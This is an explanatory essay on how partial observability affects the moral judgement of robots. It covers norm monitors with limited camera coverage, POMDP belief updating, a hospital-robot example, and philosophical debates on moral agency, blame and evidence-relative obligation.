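# How partial observability affects the moral evaluation of robot behaviour

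## What observers and robots cannot see

Partial observability means that an agent or observer lacks enough information to determine the true state of affairs. It limits both the people who judge robots and the robots themselves. A person judging a robot usually sees some of its actions, none of its internal data and rules, and only part of the situation in which it acted. The robot relies on cameras, microphones and other sensors, which cover a small part of the world and are sometimes wrong. Anyone who asks whether a delivery robot or a driverless car did wrong must account for both limits.

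An observer here is anyone or anything that judges a robot from its visible behaviour, such as a bystander, a user, a regulator, a court, or a program that monitors the robot for rule violations. Robotics took its mathematics of incomplete information from operations research, the study of efficient decisions in industry and logistics. The question of how ignorance affects guilt is much older and comes from moral philosophy and law.

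### What the observer misses

*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) studies programs that check whether agents follow norms, which are rules that oblige or forbid an action under stated conditions. A monitor can seldom observe every action, although most earlier designs assumed it could. Speed radars, for example, are expensive, so traffic authorities install only a few, and black-market deals take place where no authority is looking. In the paper's running example, three robots answer requests in six offices, and a robot may not enter an office while another robot is in it. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. In the first step, one robot moves along a filmed corridor into an empty office. The other two move, unfilmed, into the office it is leaving, so the monitor has no footage of either robot breaking the rule.

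Later footage can reveal some of the actions a monitor missed. In the next step, a camera records one of the offenders leaving that office, and the monitor can infer the missed move from the robot's known starting position. Criado and Such tested this kind of reconstruction and found that it let monitors detect noticeably more violations, as well as more cases of compliance. Even with reconstruction, a monitor can sometimes determine only that a robot broke some rule, not which action broke it.

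An observer also cannot see the robot's internal states, meaning whatever the robot stores or computes that shapes its action, such as its estimates of the world, its goals and its rules. Two robots can turn into the same corridor for quite different reasons. More cameras in the office building would have recorded the missing moves, but not the robot's goals.

Observers may also miss facts that determine whether an action is allowed. Under the rule above, whether a robot may enter an office depends on whether another robot is inside. A camera that films only the doorway records the entry but not whether it broke the rule. Criado and Such have their monitor treat a fact like this as unknown until some evidence settles it, which is better than the common habit of assuming that what nobody saw did not happen.

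### What the robot misses

The standard picture of a robot with poor information comes from Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Their robot finds its way around a large office building with a map and unreliable sensors. It sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner, or a T-junction for an L-junction. It also sometimes fails to move forward when it tries to, or turns too far. After a while, its best estimate may be that it is almost certainly in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh.

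Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, list noisy sensing, imperfect control and a changing environment among the defining features of many real robot tasks. They add that a robot may also be uncertain about itself, since the unknown state can include, for example, its own joint angles. So an engineer who reads all the robot's stored data still gets an estimate, which may be wrong even about the robot itself.

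In recent work, what the robot cannot observe is often something about a person. The robot in *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (2026) moves through a crowd toward a target and estimates where each nearby person might be heading. It starts by treating all destinations as equally likely and revises their probabilities as the person walks. The planner assumes that positions are known exactly, which overstates the accuracy of real sensors. When it searches for a route, it considers only a set number of the nearest people, so someone slightly farther away can be left out because of the planner's design rather than the sensors' limits. In *LEGS-POMDP* (2026), a robot has to find an object whose location it does not know, using ambiguous spoken instructions and pointing gestures.

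Partial observability matters for ethics because a popular way to make a machine behave well, ruling out every forbidden option and choosing among the rest, requires facts the machine may not have. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) notes that this filtering presupposes perfect knowledge of the current state of the world, and perhaps of how things will turn out. If the robot knows less than that, we have to expect morally suboptimal behaviour even when its rules are entirely correct.

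### Acting on a belief

The usual mathematical model of a robot in this position is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the present action, and not on how the robot got there. Kaelbling and colleagues build the model from six pieces:

- a set of states, each a full description of how things might stand (for the office robot, every place where it might be);
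- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a set of observations, the readings that the sensors can return;
- observation probabilities O(s′, a, o), the probability of reading o after action a has led to state s′;
- rewards R(s, a), a number that scores action a in state s.

Nothing in the definition makes the rewards moral ones. They score whatever the designers chose to score, delivery time as readily as harm.

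Because the robot cannot read off the state, it keeps a belief: a probability for every state, with all of them adding up to 1. The word carries no claim about a mind. After each action and each reading, the robot revises the belief by Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that tells how much a piece of evidence should shift an estimate. If b is the old belief, a the action and o the reading, the new belief in state s′ is

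b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the predicted probability that the robot has arrived in s′. The factor O weights that prediction by how likely the reading is in s′. Dividing by the overall probability of the reading makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. The robot is equally likely to start on any of those three. It tries to move east, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it west. If the end of the row blocks its way, it stays put. After the move, but before the robot looks, the probabilities are about 0.07 for the first square, 0.30 for the second, 0.33 for the goal and 0.30 for the fourth. If it then looks and does not see the goal, the 0.33 is ruled out, and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives 0.10 for the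 first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. After a second move east, again without sight of the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to about 0.74. The robot has learned a good deal about its position from not seeing the goal, though some doubt remains however often it repeats the move.

If the robot's model of the world is correct, its belief holds everything in its history that bears on the present state, so it can choose its actions from the belief alone. The right action depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. In a stock example, used by Lauri and colleagues, an agent faces two doors, one with a treasure behind it (worth 10) and the other with a tiger (worth −100). Listening has a reward of −1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, the agent should be 85% sure that the tiger is there, but opening the right-hand door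 has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so it should listen again. After a second growl from the left, it should be about 97% sure, and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7.

A robot with incomplete information often has good reason to act solely to gather more. Lauri and colleagues describe a driverless vehicle that slows at a junction without signals to learn what pedestrians and other drivers intend. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) describes robots that turn a shared object slightly, within strict safety limits, to draw a clarifying response from the person holding the other end. An onlooker who does not know what information the robot lacks could mistake either movement for a malfunction or something worse.

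### The observer's problem has the same form

An observer who wants to know what a robot is trying to do also faces a hidden state and noisy evidence, and must revise estimates. The main difference is that the robot is now part of the hidden state. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) extend the POMDP so that a state includes both the physical environment and a model of the other agent, which may include that agent's own beliefs and preferences. They assume that no agent can observe another's model directly. They reject treating the other agent as random noise in the environment, because an observer who does so can never learn from what the other agent does. However, if the nurse's beliefs cover the robot's beliefs, and those cover hers, the nesting has no natural end, and in general only approximate answers can be computed.

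A purely passive observer has an easier task, which Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, set out. She takes no actions of her own and only estimates, from a string of partial observations, the state of the robot and its surroundings, with the robot's goal as one hidden variable among others. To do that she needs an assumption about how a robot with a given goal behaves. Lepers and colleagues let her suppose that it mostly picks the actions that serve the goal best and sometimes picks worse ones. Everything she infers about the goal passes through this assumption. If the robot works on some other principle, she can apply Bayes' rule without a slip and still reach a false estimate. (The robot in their model sees the full state of the world and even what the observer sees, so the model covers only one of the two gaps.)

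### A nurse and a closed box

In an invented example, a nurse sees a hospital robot leave the medicine store with a closed box. Most of the robot's errands are permitted because it is taking medicine that a doctor has ordered to the ward that needs it. A few are forbidden because nobody with authority has ordered the medicine. From what she knows of the hospital, the nurse initially puts the probability that this errand is forbidden at 5%. The robot then turns into the back corridor, a route it takes on 80% of forbidden errands and 20% of permitted ones.

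Out of 1,000 errands, 50 would be forbidden, and 40 of those would use the back corridor. Of the 950 permitted errands, 190 would also use it. The robot the nurse sees there is therefore on one of 230 errands, 40 of them forbidden, so her estimate of the probability that its errand is forbidden should rise from 5% to 40/230, or about 17%.

The nurse has a reason to check the errand, but she can't conclude that the robot has done wrong, because a permitted errand is still almost five times as likely as a forbidden one. Many people would put the probability of a forbidden errand far above 17%, because they hear "80% of forbidden errands" and forget how rare those are. The 17% describes the nurse's information, not how wrong the errand is, since either someone with authority ordered the medicine or nobody did. Opening the box or ringing the pharmacy takes a minute, and as with the tiger, a modest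 probability of something serious can justify a quick check even when it is far too low to justify a verdict.

Her figure also depends on her starting estimate and on what she assumes about the corridors. Had she started from 1%, the same turn would have brought her to about 4%; from 20%, it would have brought her to 50%. If cleaners have closed the main corridor that morning, the robot takes the back one on every errand, so she learns nothing from the turn and should stay at 5%. This example contains all the gaps in an observer's view: she did not see what the robot did in the store, she cannot see the instruction it is carrying out, and she may not know about the cleaners. In *Reducing moral ambiguity in partially observed human–robot interactions*, Benn and Grastien (2021) use the term moral ambiguity for this kind of uncertainty, over whether a partly unseen robot is acting permissibly,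 and treat it as a problem for the robot's designers as well as for the person watching.

### The act, the agent and who must answer

If the nurse opens the box and finds a sedative that nobody ordered, she is no longer uncertain about the errand, but several moral questions remain open.

She can now judge the act. An act is permissible if it breaches no moral constraint that applies to it, and taking a sedative out of the store without an order breaches one.

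Judging the agent means asking whether it deserves blame, which takes more than an impermissible act. Suppose the scanner misread a label, and the robot's stored estimate gave a 99% probability that the box held the saline a doctor had asked for. A human porter misled in the same way would have done the wrong thing but might not deserve blame. Under what philosophers call the epistemic condition, an agent is to blame only if it knew, or should have known, what it was doing. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, note that an earlier account by Chockler and Halpern separates responsibility from blame, partly because an agent's degree of blame depends on what it believed. They also point out that what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently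 cannot be worked out from a POMDP's probabilities, so they use structural causal models, which are sets of equations that describe how each variable depends on others.

Holding a person or organisation answerable means requiring them to explain what happened, put it right or bear the cost. The patient who missed a dose can demand this of the hospital even if the robot deserves no blame, and even if no machine ever could. The hospital may then demand the same of the manufacturer or whoever maintains the scanner.

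Missing information affects each of these judgements differently. The nurse needed to know what was in the box and whether anyone had ordered it. To blame the robot, she would also need to know what it had stored about the box, and to assume that a robot can be blamed. To decide who is accountable, investigators would need the history of the scanner and the contracts behind it, most of which no one on the ward has seen. These gaps raise the questions of whether anyone can judge a robot morally when its inner states are hidden, how designers and observers can reduce the uncertainty, and who is responsible when some uncertainty remains.

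## Whether a robot with hidden inner states can be judged morally

A sceptic could tell the nurse that she has nothing to judge, however much she finds out about the box. The argument runs as follows:

1. Conduct is open to moral judgement only if it comes from states such as intentions, reasons or awareness.
2. An observer cannot tell whether a robot has any such states.
3. So no observer can judge a robot's conduct morally.

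Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, raises this problem for what he calls the standard account of moral responsibility. That account requires free action as well as the epistemic condition. Both requirements go back to Aristotle, and on this account nothing could meet either without consciousness. Coeckelbergh points out that even if some machines had minds, we could not tell whether a particular machine was one of them. A robot that committed mass murder would then fall outside morality, because nobody could prove that it was conscious, as the account requires. He takes this as a reason to give up the account, and he continues to judge robots morally.

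The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that nobody may judge conduct without first establishing that it comes from such states. It does not distinguish judging the act from blaming the agent, and the claim that there must be a mind behind the conduct is much easier to defend for blame than for judging the act.

### The case for requiring a mind

*Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (Himma, 2009) defines a moral agent as a being that is accountable for its behaviour under moral standards. Such a being needs two capacities. The first is free choice, which a person loses if someone injects him with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. The second is knowledge of right and wrong, which includes grasping basic moral principles and recognising the facts that make a rule apply. Himma thinks that both capacities presuppose consciousness, although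 neither description mentions it. He adds that praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can feel something like pride or shame. The hospital can reprogram its robot, but censuring it would not be rational on this view, because the robot can't feel shame.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks us to imagine creatures that behave exactly as moral agents do, giving to charity or betraying their friends, but feel nothing. Véliz argues that these creatures would do good and harm, as hurricanes do, but would not be moral agents, because nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt some. She regards robots and algorithms as partial versions of these creatures. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy groceries does what a kind person would do, but it does so because it is following an instruction, not because the person's arms ache. Its owner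 can change its behaviour by reprogramming it, but not by persuading it.

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) describes several other philosophers' related views. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that morality is not reducible to a code, so nobody can program a machine to deliberate morally. They suggested that moral judgement may also need a felt quality. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves later argued that robots cannot act for reasons because they lack consciousness, which would mean that even a robot that always did the right thing would never do it for the right reasons. Semler also lists Johnson's 2006 paper among those that seem to rely on an unstated assumption that consciousness is necessary.

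### A moral agent that feels nothing

Semler disagrees with all of them, and asks what a robot would lack if it had every capacity needed for moral agency except consciousness, in the sense of felt experience. The robot would have to act intentionally, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. People hold many beliefs without feeling anything. For example, someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport for Zurich because of that belief, without any accompanying sensation. The robot would also need moral concepts such as pain. If it knew everything about pain except how pain feels, it would still know that people in pain want the pain to stop and that causing pain is bad.

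It would also have to respond to moral reasons. If the quick way home would injure a bystander, it would have to count the injury against that route, and choose differently if the facts were different. Finally, it would need moral understanding, which Semler describes through abilities such as explaining in one's own words why something is wrong and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. Semler argues that none of this requires feeling. If morality cannot be codified, that is a problem with how engineers program machines and has nothing to do with the machines' lack of consciousness.

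Véliz could reply that a moral agent needs only some sense of what pleasure and pain are, not experience of every kind of pain, and the people in Semler's examples all have that sense. Semler admits that the argument is partly speculative, since nothing that exists now has moral understanding without consciousness. Theories that base responsibility on emotion would also exclude the robot. So the argument is stronger as support for the claim that moral requirements could apply to such a machine than as an answer to Himma's doubt about whether there is any point in censuring it.

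Only the robot could directly observe its felt experience, if it had any, but other people can test whether it responds to reasons by changing the reasons and watching what it does. If Semler is right, nobody needs to establish when a machine has become conscious in order to know whether it is a moral agent. Semler says that ATMs and simple chatbots do not qualify as moral agents, and expects the necessary capacities to be hard to build.

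### Morality without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, reject the demand for mental states outright. They defend what they call "mind-less morality", in which a moral agent is anything that can perform actions for good or evil, with or without free will, mental states or responsibility. They give three guidelines for what counts as an agent:

- interactivity, meaning that it changes state in response to a stimulus;
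- autonomy, meaning that it can change state without a stimulus;
- adaptability, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether something meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features someone chooses to observe. Suppose the nurse observes only where the hospital robot goes and when. It stops if she steps in front of it, sets off at six without anyone calling it, and takes the ramp after a week of crowded lifts. At her level, it meets all three criteria. An engineer who observes the program may find one fixed procedure that picks the fastest route from a list of recent travel times. Only the list changes, so at the engineer's level the robot isn't adaptable.

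Floridi and Sanders then define morality as a threshold on the observed features, which works best when those features are numbers. The hospital might require the robot to stay at least half a metre from every patient. The robot is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any violates it.

Floridi and Sanders' definition seems to suit an observer who cannot see inside the robot, but partial observability affects its two verdicts differently. One reliable recording of the robot 30 centimetres from a patient is enough to show that it is evil, whereas showing that it is good requires recordings of everything it did. The definition also makes no allowance for ignorance, so a robot with a faulty distance sensor is as evil as one that a saboteur has programmed to frighten patients. Floridi and Sanders can accept this because they separate morality from responsibility,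 but as a result, calling a robot "evil" in their sense does not establish that it is guilty.

Critics have attacked both the criteria and the levels. Véliz replies that tornadoes also operate without human help, so that kind of autonomy is not a sign of moral agency. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* contrasts the user's level with the designer's, from which a machine run by a table that nothing can modify is clearly different from a human agent. It concludes that this machine is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. *Levels of abstraction and morality* also criticises the three criteria, and objects that Floridi and Sanders essentially treat moral agents as systems viewed through a particular level.

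This dependence on levels means that a robot could count as a moral agent just because the observer does not know how it works. The nurse could correctly call the robot an agent while the engineer correctly denied it, and reading the technical manual could change the nurse's answer. That may be harmless if "agent" is only a convenient way to classify systems, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who should pay compensation.

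Part of the disagreement is over the definition of "moral agent". Himma's definition requires accountability and Floridi and Sanders's does not, so the same robot could be a moral agent by their definition but not by his.

### Wrong acts that nobody is to blame for

Someone can reject this theory and still doubt that moral judgement always requires a mind. The nurse who finds the sedative can judge the act wrong, stop the robot and return the drug without having any opinion about the robot's inner life.

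In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the messages Twitter users sent it. Some users coaxed Tay into making sexist and racist remarks, and many people thought it was at fault. Alaieri and Vellino say that Tay was blameless because it never intended to offend, but the remarks were racist regardless of intent.

Defenders of the standard account could object that something without a mind does not act at all. Himma points out that trees grow leaves without performing any act, and we don't call a hurricane's path wrong. But a robot, as Alaieri and Vellino describe it, gathers and analyses information, generates alternatives, selects one and carries it out, which trees and hurricanes don't do. We can judge the robot's selection against a norm and, if it fails, change how the robot selects.

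Anyone who still dislikes calling this a wrong act can use another term. Brey (2014) treats technological artefacts as moral factors rather than moral agents. Floridi and Sanders, in *Artificial Evil*, had earlier described a hybrid kind of evil, distinct from both the evil people do and natural disasters such as earthquakes. The nurse has the same reasons to stop the robot whichever term is used.

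Some norms depend on what happens inside the agent. Alaieri and Vellino list ten moral rules proposed by the philosopher Bernard Gert, including rules against killing and deceiving. A witness can see that a robot has killed someone without knowing anything about its program. To establish that it deceived someone, she would also have to know whether the information it gave conflicted with what it had stored. She can't see this by watching the robot, but she can check its records without having to prove that it is conscious.

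The sceptic is therefore wrong to require that a robot have a mind for any moral judgement of it. The requirement remains plausible for blame, where Himma's and Véliz's arguments are strongest.

### Unknown minds or absent ones

The sceptic says we cannot tell whether a robot has the necessary states. Some philosophers who think blame requires a mind believe we can tell, and that robots lack these states. Véliz concedes that she cannot prove beyond all doubt that an algorithm feels nothing, but says she can't prove it of a rock either. She sees too little evidence that either has a mind, and thinks the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims that algorithms are sentient. She allows that caution may be warranted if machines become much more like us, probably with bodies like ours.

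Her view and the sceptic's both mean that we should not blame the hospital robot, but they have different practical consequences. If the robot's mind is merely unknown, better evidence might one day make it a proper target of blame. If we have good reason to think that it has no mind, more footage of its deliveries will not help, and attention should turn to people. Véliz insists that the question matters in practice because someone else must take responsibility for what machines do if they are not moral agents. (Whether there is always a suitable person is the problem of responsibility gaps.)

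### Other people's minds

The sceptic's standard of proof would also rule out moral judgements of people. Nobody can observe another person's consciousness directly, and philosophers still disagree about what justifies our belief that other people are conscious. Since almost everyone thinks we can judge one another morally, something less than proof must be enough.

Coeckelbergh thinks we can judge robots as we judge people, by how they appear to us, to the extent that they appear similar to us. A murder trial, for example, may depend on whether the accused was responsible for his actions. The court decides this by reconstructing the crime and the history between the people involved, and by judging from how the accused appears, without looking into his mind for free will. Coeckelbergh calls what we ascribe to robots virtual agency and virtual responsibility, and says that any blame or punishment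 that follows should also be virtual. Some reconstructions are still more adequate than others, so not every impression is equally good.

The comparison with people refutes the demand for proof, but it doesn't show that we have equally good evidence of experience in robots. I know from my own case that a living human body can come with experience, and other people have bodies like mine. Véliz stresses that much of human feeling is bodily, as with a racing heart or goose bumps. A delivery robot has neither a living body nor these reactions, so the inference from my own case to the robot's is much weaker.

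Manufacturers can also choose a robot's appearance. A company could put the same program in two robots, giving one a worried face and a hesitant voice and leaving the other as a plain box. If responsibility followed appearance, the first robot might be responsible for an accident and the second not. Coeckelbergh could answer that a careful observer would learn to discount the face. But that observer would be correcting appearances because she thinks they can mislead her about something else. In *Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics*, Torrance (2014) defends a realist position along these lines. He argues that physical and biological facts constrain social life, and that which properties an artificial participant would need is a question for objective scientific inquiry. Experiments on how readily people attribute minds to robots can't settle that question, since they measure observers'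 reactions.

### Consistent behaviour as evidence

A behaviourist about moral agency holds that consistent outward behaviour is enough evidence of it. On this view, if a robot keeps its promises, helps people in difficulty and makes amends for its mistakes, year after year, we should treat it as we would a person who behaved that way. Some theories of belief support this approach. Under interpretationism, as Semler describes it, having a belief requires only the appropriate patterns of behaviour. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, also relies heavily on what observers can see. He requires that a robot be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, that its behaviour show an understanding of its responsibility to others, and that we can explain this behaviour only by ascribing to the robot some predisposition or "intention" to do good or harm.

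That last condition is hard to satisfy because Sullins's test requires comparing an explanation with every alternative, and the observer may not know them all. The nurse may find no better explanation for a robot's habits than an intention to help, while an engineer explains the same habits by the robot's route-planning procedure.

Véliz objects that machines resemble us only in particular tasks. An algorithm can select job candidates, but it can't develop a passion for French comedies. A person's good conduct at work is evidence of a mind partly because the person also does so many other things that suggest one, and a machine built for one job doesn't. The behaviourist can reply that, by this standard, a robot only needs to show more behaviour over a wider range, which a future robot might do.

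A further objection is that different inner workings can produce the same record. One robot may avoid the children's ward at night because its program gives weight to the children's sleep, and another because the ward's door is too narrow. They will behave identically until someone widens the door. On Semler's account, moral agency depends partly on what a robot would have done had different reasons applied, and a record of past deliveries shows little of that.

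Testers can learn something about a robot's hidden states by giving it the same errand repeatedly and changing one fact each time, such as whether the children are asleep. They can also restore its memory between trials so that it meets each version as if for the first time, which nobody can do with a human suspect. In this respect, behavioural evidence about robots is better than behavioural evidence about people, though it still covers only the cases that testers thought to try.

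### Reading the code

Engineers can also copy the hospital robot's memory and read the probability it stored that the box contained saline, whereas no court can extract a comparable figure from a porter. If the controller consists of written rules, engineers can often trace which rule led to which movement, and Alaieri and Vellino expect such controllers to give clear explanations. The robot's internal states are therefore hidden from the nurse but much less so from the manufacturer.

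Large learned networks complicate this. Such a network turns sensor readings into actions through a great many numerical settings, which are adjusted by training rather than chosen individually by a programmer. An engineer can print every setting and record each step of the calculation that sent the robot to the medicine store, and still not know what goal it was pursuing, or whether "goal" is the right word. Alaieri and Vellino wrote soon after AlphaGo, a program that uses learned networks to play the board game Go, had played the champion Lee Se-dol. Even its developers found it difficult to explain its errors and its brilliant moves. Researchers have since developed methods for working out what parts of a network compute, so the example does not show that the difficulty is permanent.

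In a case like this, the engineer has all the numbers but does not fully know the robot's reasons. Levels of abstraction are useful for describing her position, whatever one thinks of them as a theory of agency, because the numbers are at one level and the answer she needs is at another.

People who cannot observe a robot's inner states can judge it too harshly or too favorably. Alaieri and Vellino imagine a robot that faces a complicated dilemma, calculates the consequences correctly and picks the best option. A person who cannot follow the calculation may conclude that the robot acted unethically. She could also approve of a choice that looked sensible but came from a bad calculation.

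Inspecting the robot's program and memory does not settle whether it is conscious. Himma and Semler could agree on everything the inspection shows and still disagree about whether blame requires consciousness.

### Three doubts about a robot's mind

The sceptic's claim that we cannot tell what lies behind a robot's conduct combines three separate doubts. An observer may be unsure whether the robot has a mind, meaning that it feels or understands anything. She may be unsure what its mind or controller contains, such as the goal it was pursuing or the rule it applied. She may also be unsure which facts it had when it acted.

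Doubt about whether a robot has a mind matters most for blame, and it may last a long time because philosophers disagree about what would settle it. Whether anyone ordered the sedative is a separate question that doesn't depend on whether the robot has a mind.

A nurse can wonder why a human porter took the back corridor without doubting that he has a mind. She can have the same uncertainty about a robot that she is sure has no mind, because its controller may be working towards one destination or another. Engineers can often find out which by reading the controller's rules or running tests, although this is harder when the controller is a learned network. The answer matters for predicting what the robot will do next and for norms such as the one against deception.

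Doubt about which facts the robot had is often the easiest to resolve. If the robot kept a log, an engineer can look up what the scanner read when it pointed at the box, even if she has no view on machine consciousness and can't interpret the rest of the controller. Himma's account of moral knowledge includes the ability to recognise the facts that make a rule apply, and a robot with good rules can still fail at that. If the scanner read "saline", the hospital should repair the scanner, and rewriting the robot's rules would not help. If it read "sedative", the robot had the correct information, and the engineer has to find out what the controller did with it.

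## Right and wrong for a robot that lacks information

Suppose the scanner read "saline" when the robot picked up the sedative. One could say that the robot did wrong but has an excuse, or that it did nothing wrong, because all its information indicated that a doctor had ordered what was in the box. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Zimmerman describes the same disagreement among philosophers about human conduct. Some think that ignorance affects what a person ought to do, and others think that it affects only how we should judge her afterwards. Zimmerman thinks it affects both.

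Defining a permissible act as one that breaches no moral constraint leaves open whether the constraints concern the facts or the robot's evidence about them. For example, a rule against taking drugs that nobody ordered could refer to what is in the box or to what the robot had good reason to think was in it.

### Facts, beliefs and evidence

An act is right relative to the facts if it is the best one available given how things really are, whether or not anyone knows it. It is right relative to the agent's beliefs if it is the best one given what the agent believes, and right relative to the evidence if it is the best one given what the agent's information supports, which may differ from what the agent believes. Philosophers usually call these the objective, subjective and prospective views of obligation.

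*On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation* (Zimmerman, 2007) compares the three views using a promise to return a borrowed book by Friday. W. D. Ross held in 1930 that whether the borrower does his duty depends on whether the book arrives on time, not on how carefully he packed it. By 1939 Ross had changed his mind and thought that the duty was only to aim at the book's arrival. Zimmerman rejects both views and says that the borrower must do whatever is most likely to get the book there.

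Here, a robot's beliefs are the probabilities it stores, and its evidence is its sensor readings and the other information it has been given. If the software that turns readings into probabilities has a fault, the robot's beliefs may not match what its evidence supports. An engineer with access to both can check for a mismatch.

### Three drugs and a test

A case that Frank Jackson published in 1991 separates the standards. In a version with invented numbers, a medical robot must treat a patient who has a painful but minor skin disease. Drug A will certainly relieve most of the symptoms, which is worth 70. One of drugs B and C would cure the patient, which is worth 100, and the other would kill him, which is worth −1,000. The robot has no information about which is which.

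| Option | Possible results | Value on average |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 70 | 70 |
| Drug B | 100 or −1,000, equally likely | −450 |
| Drug C | 100 or −1,000, equally likely | −450 |
| Test first, then give the cure | 100 − 5 | 95 |

Without the test, the robot should give A, because a blind choice of B is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450 on average. It should do so even though it can work out that A is certainly not the best drug on the facts, since either B or C would cure the patient completely.

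The simplest belief-relative rule, "do whatever you believe is best", gives no answer here because there is no particular drug that the robot believes is best. A more careful version has the robot weigh the options by its own probabilities. Suppose a software fault has made it store a 99% probability that B is the cure, which nothing in its readings supports. By its own probabilities, B has an expected value of 89, so it gives B, and the patient happens to recover. The choice was right on the facts and right by the robot's beliefs, but wrong on its evidence. An observer who saw only the recovery would have no reason to object, although the same fault could kill the next patient.

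Now suppose the robot can run a test that identifies the cure without error, but the delay and discomfort lower the value of the outcome by 5. Testing first is worth 95, so giving A at once is no longer right, though it was right when no test was available. The robot would be at fault for not seeking the information first. A robot can also get information by asking a person, such as the ward pharmacist.

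The duty to seek information depends on how good the information would be. The robot should prefer B to the safe drug, A, only if it is more than about 97.3% sure that B is the cure. A test that is right 97% of the time can't make it that sure, so the robot would give A whatever the result and lose 5 by testing. If the test is right 99% of the time, testing first is worth 84, and the robot should do it.

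### The argument over conscientious doctors

*The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (Smith 2011) describes how Zimmerman uses a version of Jackson's case to defend the evidence-relative view. Jill, a doctor, can give a safe drug worth 40 or one of two others, each of which has an even chance of a complete cure (50) or death (−100). A conscientious doctor would give the safe drug, but on the fact-relative view Jill knows that giving it is wrong. Zimmerman holds that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be morally wrong overall, so he concludes that the fact-relative view is mistaken about Jill's obligation.

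Zimmerman rejects the natural compromise that Jill objectively ought to give one drug and subjectively ought to give another. He argues that Jill wants to know what to do, and that with two answers she still wouldn't know which drug to give.

Smith objects that the same argument can be used to reject Zimmerman's own view. Harry, a doctor, has a patient with a tremor. He can do nothing, which at worst leaves her unable to use her right foot, or try one of two treatments that might leave her unable to use a hand. The worst results of these three options are worth −30, −110 and −160. He has no idea how probable any of them is, but a reliable senior colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still do nothing, to avoid the risk to the patient's hands. If Harry did nothing, he would be doing what he knows is wrong on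 the evidence-relative view. By Zimmerman's reasoning, we should therefore reject that view too and adopt a rule that minimises the worst possible loss. We might have to reject that rule in turn. Smith concludes that the argument is defective and can't establish any view of obligation.

Zimmerman changed his view in response. According to a review of his 2014 book *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he now counts only the evidence an agent has actually used to form justified beliefs. Harry never worked out the probabilities, so they don't affect what he ought to do. The reviewer finds that this has odd results. If you ask a better-informed adviser which of two options to take, whichever she names becomes the right one for you, because her answer changes your justified beliefs. This is so even if she names the option she knows will be disastrous. The reviewer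 also thinks that conscientious people gather information largely to discover what they already ought to do, whereas on Zimmerman's account new information changes what they ought to do.

The dispute matters less for building a medical robot than for defining "ought". Smith agrees that Jill should, in some sense, give the safe drug, and a robot told to "give whichever drug cures the patient" could not follow that instruction. The evidence-relative standard is the sensible one for judging how a robot chooses. The facts still matter, because the purpose of the test is to find out which drug cures the patient, and a patient poisoned by the robot suffers the same harm whatever evidence the robot had.

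Zimmerman's revision is harder to accept for a robot. Suppose a robot's camera has stored a clear picture of a warning label, but nobody has programmed the robot to read labels. If its evidence includes only the information it has processed, its choice may be right on that evidence. That could be a fair verdict on the choice, but it doesn't address whether someone should have made the robot read the label.

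### When not knowing is an excuse

Disagreement over the epistemic condition is mostly about what an agent "should have known". A human porter misled by a scanner has a good excuse if the scanner had always worked and showed no sign of a fault. But if a warning light had come on that morning and he had ignored it to avoid being late for lunch, his ignorance of what was in the box would be his own fault and would not excuse him. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance.

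The harder case is a porter who didn't notice the light. Zimmerman holds that all blame must trace back to something the agent did while knowing it was wrong. Philosophy News calls this the "origination thesis" and explains that it is radical because most ignorance probably doesn't begin with deliberate wrongdoing, so many everyday judgements of blame would be mistaken. On this view the porter is blameless unless his inattention goes back to something he knew he shouldn't do, such as staying up all night before a shift. Someone who thinks "should have known" covers ordinary carelessness can blame him simply because a reasonably attentive porter would have seen the light.

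The hospital robot did not choose its scanner, its training data or the procedure that decides when it scans again. If nobody gave it a way to notice a scanner fault, it makes little sense to say that it should have noticed one. An evaluator looking for an earlier failure has to look at people, such as the engineer who chose a cheap scanner despite bad test results, or the manager who switched off a second check because it slowed deliveries. The evaluator also has to ask what those people knew. If the manager was told that the second check was redundant, she may have an excuse, and the person who told her may be to blame instead.

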